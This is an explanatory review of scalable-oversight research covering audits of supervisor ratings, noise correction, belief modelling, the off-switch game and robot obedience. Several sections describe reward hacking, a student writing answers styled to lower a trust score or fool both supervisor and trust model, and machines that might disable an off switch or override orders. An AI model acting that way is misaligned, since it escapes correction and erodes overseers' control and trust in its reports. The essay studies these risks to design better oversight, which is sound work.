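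Mistakes among the highest-rated answers do the most damage in training, according to *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the true quality of the student's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the supervisor's rating and τ = 0.01. With a perfect supervisor, the average quality after training is 0.99. If the supervisor reverses the order of the worst 40% of answers, the average is still 0.99, because the trained student almost never gives those answers. If the supervisor reverses the order of the best 40%, the average falls to 0.61.

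Zhang and colleagues experimented with *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. On medical questions, the student beat a reference model in 22.4% of comparisons when they refined each rubric using one pair of good answers, and in 26.5% when they used one pair of better answers. This indirectly supports concentrating audits on top-rated answers. But the same AI model wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the results show better agreement with that model, not necessarily better answers.

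The highest-rated answers also change during training, so old audits become less useful. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) collected new preferences on the student's latest answers in each of four rounds and retrained the reward model. Reward hacking decreased, but the gains slowed after three rounds and some hacking remained after the fourth. Keeping the preferences from all rounds and restarting the student from its original state each time worked best. Students that continued from their latest state often failed to recover from earlier hacking. The experiments used small models, and a larger reward model stood in for the ground truth.

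A developer may also want to audit the cases where a true answer would help training most. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) get true labels for a small, selected set of training questions and use estimated labels for the rest. They report that this makes training more stable and improves results on a limited budget.

The share of true answers needed varies widely between studies. Rentschler and Roberts found that true answers to 1% of questions were almost enough, while Egashira and colleagues needed them on every second training step to prevent a collapse.

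Audits can also correct the student's reward before the developer has identified any blind spot. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests rewards of the form

R = s + V × (y − s)/p,

where s is the supervisor's score, y is the true score, p is the chance of an audit, and V is 1 if there is an audit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the supervisor gives a wrong answer a score of 1 when it should get 0. If p is 5%, the student earns 1 without an audit and 1 − 1/0.05 = −19 with one. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, so the answer earns its true score on average.

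The drawback is noise, because the rewards for this answer have a standard deviation of about 4.4, while the true difference between a right and a wrong answer is only 1. Auditing top-rated answers half of the time would raise the reward after an audit from −19 to −1 and reduce the standard deviation to 1. The developer can audit different answers at different rates without changing the average reward, as long as the formula uses each answer's own audit rate as p and that rate is never zero.

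## What should follow when a supervisor is judged not competent, and who should decide?

An audit replaces a doubtful judgment with the truth, but a developer can audit only a limited number of judgments. The developer can discard the other judgments with low competence estimates, correct for their errors, reinterpret them in light of what the supervisor believed, or ask the supervisor an easier question. Who estimates the supervisor's competence also matters, because a student that can lower the estimate may escape correction.

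### Discarding the judgment

Chow's rule determines when withholding a judgment does less harm than using it, but it doesn't cover what the student learns instead. In the 900-input example, a developer who withholds the judgments on the 100 harder inputs trains the student only on the 800 easier ones. The student will still face hard questions later, and its answers will depend on how well it generalizes from the easier ones. Filtering by trust score has the same drawback, since it can strongly favour easy problems.

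If the student is trained with rewards, the developer also has to decide what reward an answer gets when the developer withholds the supervisor's judgment. Suppose an approved answer gets 1 and a rejected one gets 0. If an unjudged answer also gets 0, training pushes the student away from every topic on which the developer distrusts the supervisor, even where the student is right. If it gets 0.5, a student whose ordinary answers win approval 30% of the time gets more reward by writing answers that the developer will leave unjudged. Dropping unjudged answers from training avoids both problems, but then nothing corrects the student's mistakes on those topics.

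### Correcting for the errors

A developer who knows how often the supervisor errs can keep the judgments and adjust for the errors. Suppose a supervisor compares careful answers with flattering ones and picks the worse answer with probability e. If the careful answer is really better in a share p of the comparisons, the supervisor prefers it in a share

s = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p), so p = (s − e)/(1 − 2e).

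If e is 20% and the supervisor prefers the careful answer 62% of the time, then p = 0.42/0.6 = 70%.

Random errors do fairly little harm even without a correction. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same scaling trend with noisy preferences as with clean ones, even though 33.6% of the 300,000 labels were randomly flipped.

The correction fails if the error rate shifts. Suppose training makes the flattering answers more persuasive, so e rises to 60%. The supervisor now prefers the careful answer 46% of the time. A developer who still assumes e is 20% gets p = 0.26/0.6 = 43%, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 46%.

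Errors that depend on the input are also hard to correct. In simulated control tasks, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* found that a leading noise-robust method learned much less well in some settings where errors were correlated with particular features of the behaviour. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues adjust the correction for each pair of answers. But this requires an error rate for each pair, so the correction can only be as good as the estimate of the supervisor's competence on that pair.

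Giving doubtful judgments less weight is a milder remedy. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and training the student with those probabilities as weights. A low weight helps if there are better judgments to outweigh the bad ones. If every judgment about tax law is wrong in the same way and has a weight of 0.1, the student still learns the mistake, but more slowly.

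*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) also allows for reversing a supervisor's judgments. It replaces the rationality parameter β in the usual formula for preferences with a trust value between −1 and 1 for each supervisor. Training adjusts these values together with the rewards the student is learning to assign. A trust value near zero means the judgments are noise, and a negative one means the opposite of each judgment is informative.

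In a simulated robot task with three reliable supervisors and one who always favoured the worse behaviour, this method reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for training on the true reward and near zero for giving every supervisor equal weight. But a single trust value can't show that a supervisor is reliable on some inputs and unreliable on others. When the fourth supervisor reversed their preferences only some of the time, at random, their trust value ended up near zero or slightly positive. A supervisor who is right about chemistry and reliably wrong about tax law would probably get a similar value, which would be a poor guide to both subjects.

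### Reinterpreting the judgment

In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it had grasped it. Although they misread the video, they knew what they wanted the hand to do. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting such approval to the behaviour the evaluator believed had taken place, so that the robot learns to grasp the ball.

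In this model, a supervisor cares about certain features of the student's work, and each feature has an unknown value. The feedback is the total value of the features the supervisor believes are present, while the correct score is the total value of those actually present. If the developer knows what the supervisor believed in enough cases, the developer can work out the values from the feedback.

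One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns computer programs with security flaws. With made-up scores, it might look like this:

| Program | Really contains | Supervisor believes it contains | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | working code and a security flaw | working code | 3 |
| B | working code and a security flaw | working code and a security flaw | −2 |

The feedback on program A shows that working code is worth 3, but not whether the supervisor likes or dislikes flaws. The feedback on program B shows that a flaw is worth −2 − 3 = −5. The developer can now correct the supervisor's score for program A from 3 to −2.

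The result depends on correct beliefs about what the supervisor noticed. Suppose the developer has learned from other programs that working code is worth 3, and wrongly assumes that the supervisor noticed the flaw in program A. The feedback of 3 would then imply that the flaw is worth 0, and the student would learn that security flaws are harmless.

Belief modelling also requires the developer to know what the program really contains, which is often what the supervisor can't determine. If a tool could find the flaw, showing it to the supervisor and asking again would usually be simpler. Belief modelling therefore seems most useful when the developer can't collect the feedback again or the supervisor saw only part of what happened.

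Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of the supervisor's beliefs can replace an exact one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact one allows, and if the feedback still leaves only one possible scoring of the student's behaviour. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and they don't test this.

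*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* makes the related proposal of changing the statistical model of preferences to account for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models from existing methods did.

### Asking a narrower question

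A supervisor who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to rule something out. For example, a cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but still be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to measure a student's accuracy on multiple-choice questions when nobody knows all the answers.

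Each of the K options belongs to the field of one expert. For each question, the developer picks an expert at random and asks whether the answer is the option in that expert's field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong option. Let q be the share of the "no" cases in which the student avoided the ruled-out option. The student's accuracy is then

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

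To see why, suppose there are four options and the student picks the ruled-out one 10% of the time, so q is 0.9. Only a wrong answer can match the ruled-out option, and it does so a third of the time, because the expert was equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong options. So the student is wrong 30% of the time and right 70% of the time, which agrees with the formula, 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

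A "no" is less informative than a correct answer, so the developer needs more "no" answers to reach the same precision. The number needed is larger by a factor of 1 + (K − 2)/A, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. This factor is about 3.9 for four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 for 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on several benchmarks. On medical exam questions, 300 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. On mathematics questions, they gave 48.4%, compared with 44.2% from the full answer key, with a typical error of about eight percentage points. Combining ruled-out options with some correct answers brought the estimate to within one point of the full answer key in four of five tests. The method did badly on a set of fewer than 500 financial reports from 16 industries, where ruled-out options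 alone gave a typical error of 16 points.

The experimenters also used ruled-out options to guide an automatic search for better ways to organize AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions. The experimenters tried both the raw share q and the corrected accuracy as the score to maximize and reported whichever worked better, which makes the gains look somewhat larger.

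In all these tests, the experimenters generated the experts' replies from the known answers, so the results show that the formula works when the experts are right. If experts in the four-option example wrongly said "no" to the correct option in their own field 10% of the time, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 64%. The choice of expert also has to be random. If the developer tended to ask about implausible options, the student might avoid the ruled-out option 98% of the time, and the estimate would be 94%.

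Here the expert judges the question without seeing the student's answer, so the student can't win approval with a persuasive mistake. But the formula gives only average accuracy. If the expert rules out the option the student chose, the student is wrong, but if the expert rules out a different one, the chance that the student is right rises only from 70% to 0.7/0.9 = 78%.

### When should a machine accept correction?

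So far the developer has decided how much to trust the supervisor, but a capable AI system might estimate the supervisor's competence itself and use that estimate to decide whether to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this decision in a simple model with a machine and a person. The machine is designed to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the machine off.

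Suppose the machine gives the action a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, describe human error by the probability p that the person makes the right choice. The machine's options then have these expected values:

| Option | Expected value |
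|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Ask a person who is always right | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Ask a person who is right with probability p | 0.6 × p × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − p) × 10 = 10p − 4 |

Asking is best if 10p − 4 is more than 2, so p must be above 0.6. If the machine were 95% sure the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and asking 10p − 0.5, so p would have to be above 0.95. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, a machine that favours the action should ask only if the person is more likely to be right than the machine is. The machine's incentive to accept correction therefore depends on its estimate of the person's competence.

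Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never loses by asking a perfectly rational person before acting, and that it gains by asking if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. A machine that is certain has no reason to ask anyone who might make a mistake. Sometimes it is right not to defer to a person because, as they point out, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

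Making a machine less certain than its evidence warrants might lead it to accept more correction, but would also make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the machine was most useful to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when it had more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the machine can learn what the person wants only from whether the person switches it off. If it had other sources, it might disable the off switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

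Wängberg and colleagues let the person's accuracy differ between good and bad actions. The earlier supervisor approves correct solutions 90% of the time, rejects clumsy mistakes 95% of the time and rejects polished ones only 20% of the time. If the machine's bad actions look like clumsy mistakes, asking is worth 5.4 − 0.2 = 5.2. If they look like polished ones, asking is worth 5.4 − 3.2 = 2.2, barely more than acting alone. Training that makes mistakes more persuasive therefore gives the machine less reason to ask.

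### When disobedience helps and when it backfires

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a machine that receives a long series of orders from a person. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it, and they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The machine uses all the orders so far to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of an action. It then takes the action that scores best on that estimate, even if the person ordered something else.

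If the machine's model of the person is right, the best version of this strategy is never worse on average than obeying every order. It is better unless the person is perfectly rational, because occasional mistakes have little influence on an estimate based on many orders. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the machine disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. People who made more mistakes gained more in the end, but the machine took longer to learn what they wanted.

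The advantage can disappear if the machine's model leaves out something that the person cares about. Suppose a machine can run at three speeds, and the person orders the middle one because it is the quietest. If the machine's model includes only speed, and assumes that faster is either always better or always worse, then no preference it can represent makes the middle speed best, so the machine treats a sensible order as a mistake. In the simulations, machines whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Machines whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than machines that always obeyed.

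A wrong estimate of how often the person errs did less harm when the machine chose the preferences that made the observed orders most probable, because its actions then did not depend on the assumed error level. The theoretically optimal machine, which also considers how likely different preferences were beforehand, lacked this protection.

Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. The machine obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. A machine with the right features nearly always would, so if it often would not, it assumes that its model is missing something and continues to obey. In the simulations, this helped machines with missing features without hurting the others in the long run. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders,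 but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

### Who should hold the estimate?

A student allowed to judge its supervisor may learn more by discounting bad feedback, as the robots did in Hosseini and colleagues' experiments. A capable student may also know more about a question than anyone else available. The danger is that the student will treat disagreement with its own views as evidence that the supervisor is incompetent.

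Hosseini and colleagues' method shows how this can happen without any intent to escape correction. It raises a supervisor's trust value when their preferences agree with the rewards the student has learned so far. As with the Dawid-Skene model, a mirror-image solution fits the data equally well, here with the sign of every reward and trust value reversed. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the learned reward was reasonably close to the true one.

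| Supervisors | Student starts with no opinion | Student starts with a strong random opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

A student without an opinion follows the majority, while one with a strong opinion tends to trust whoever shares it. When most supervisors were reliable, weak opinions did little harm, and at least 92% of runs still succeeded with starting opinions about as strong as those of an ordinary untrained network. But a language model has learned a great deal before it receives feedback, so it is more likely to resemble the student with strong opinions. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that reversing a dissenter's judgments could override a legitimate minority view.

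A separate model avoids this circularity if the developer trains it on audits rather than on agreement with the student. But if its estimate affects the reward, the student will also learn to exploit the estimate's mistakes. The estimate would affect the reward if, for example, the developer counted an approval as 1 and a rejection as −1, then multiplied each verdict by a trust score between 0 and 1.

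| Student's answer | Verdict | Trust score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, ordinary style | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Wrong, in a style that lowers the trust score | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Wrong, fools both the supervisor and the trust model | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The student can reduce its penalty from 0.9 to 0.1 without correcting anything, by writing in a style that makes the supervisor look incompetent. It can do better still by finding mistakes that fool both the supervisor and the trust model. Computing the trust score from the question alone would stop the student's answers from affecting it, but the score would then be the same for clumsy and polished mistakes on the same question.

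Using a low trust score to trigger an audit is safer than using it to reduce the penalty. If the developer audits the third answer in the table and gives the student the reward that answer deserves, the student gains nothing from the unusual style. Auditing only low-scoring answers would miss the fourth answer, whose trust score is high, so the developer also needs to audit some answers with high scores.

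People can't estimate competence for every answer in a large training run, and Recchia and colleagues found that people's own confidence is unreliable. But people can decide which supervisors to use, how many audits to pay for and when to stop training. If they make these decisions instead of the student, a wrong estimate by the student of the supervisor's competence will do less damage.

A student's objections can still be useful. If the student has evidence that a rejection was a mistake, the developer can audit the case and leave the rejection in force until the result is known. If the objection is correct, the audit improves the training data. Otherwise, the developer has done an unnecessary audit, but the student doesn't get a better reward.
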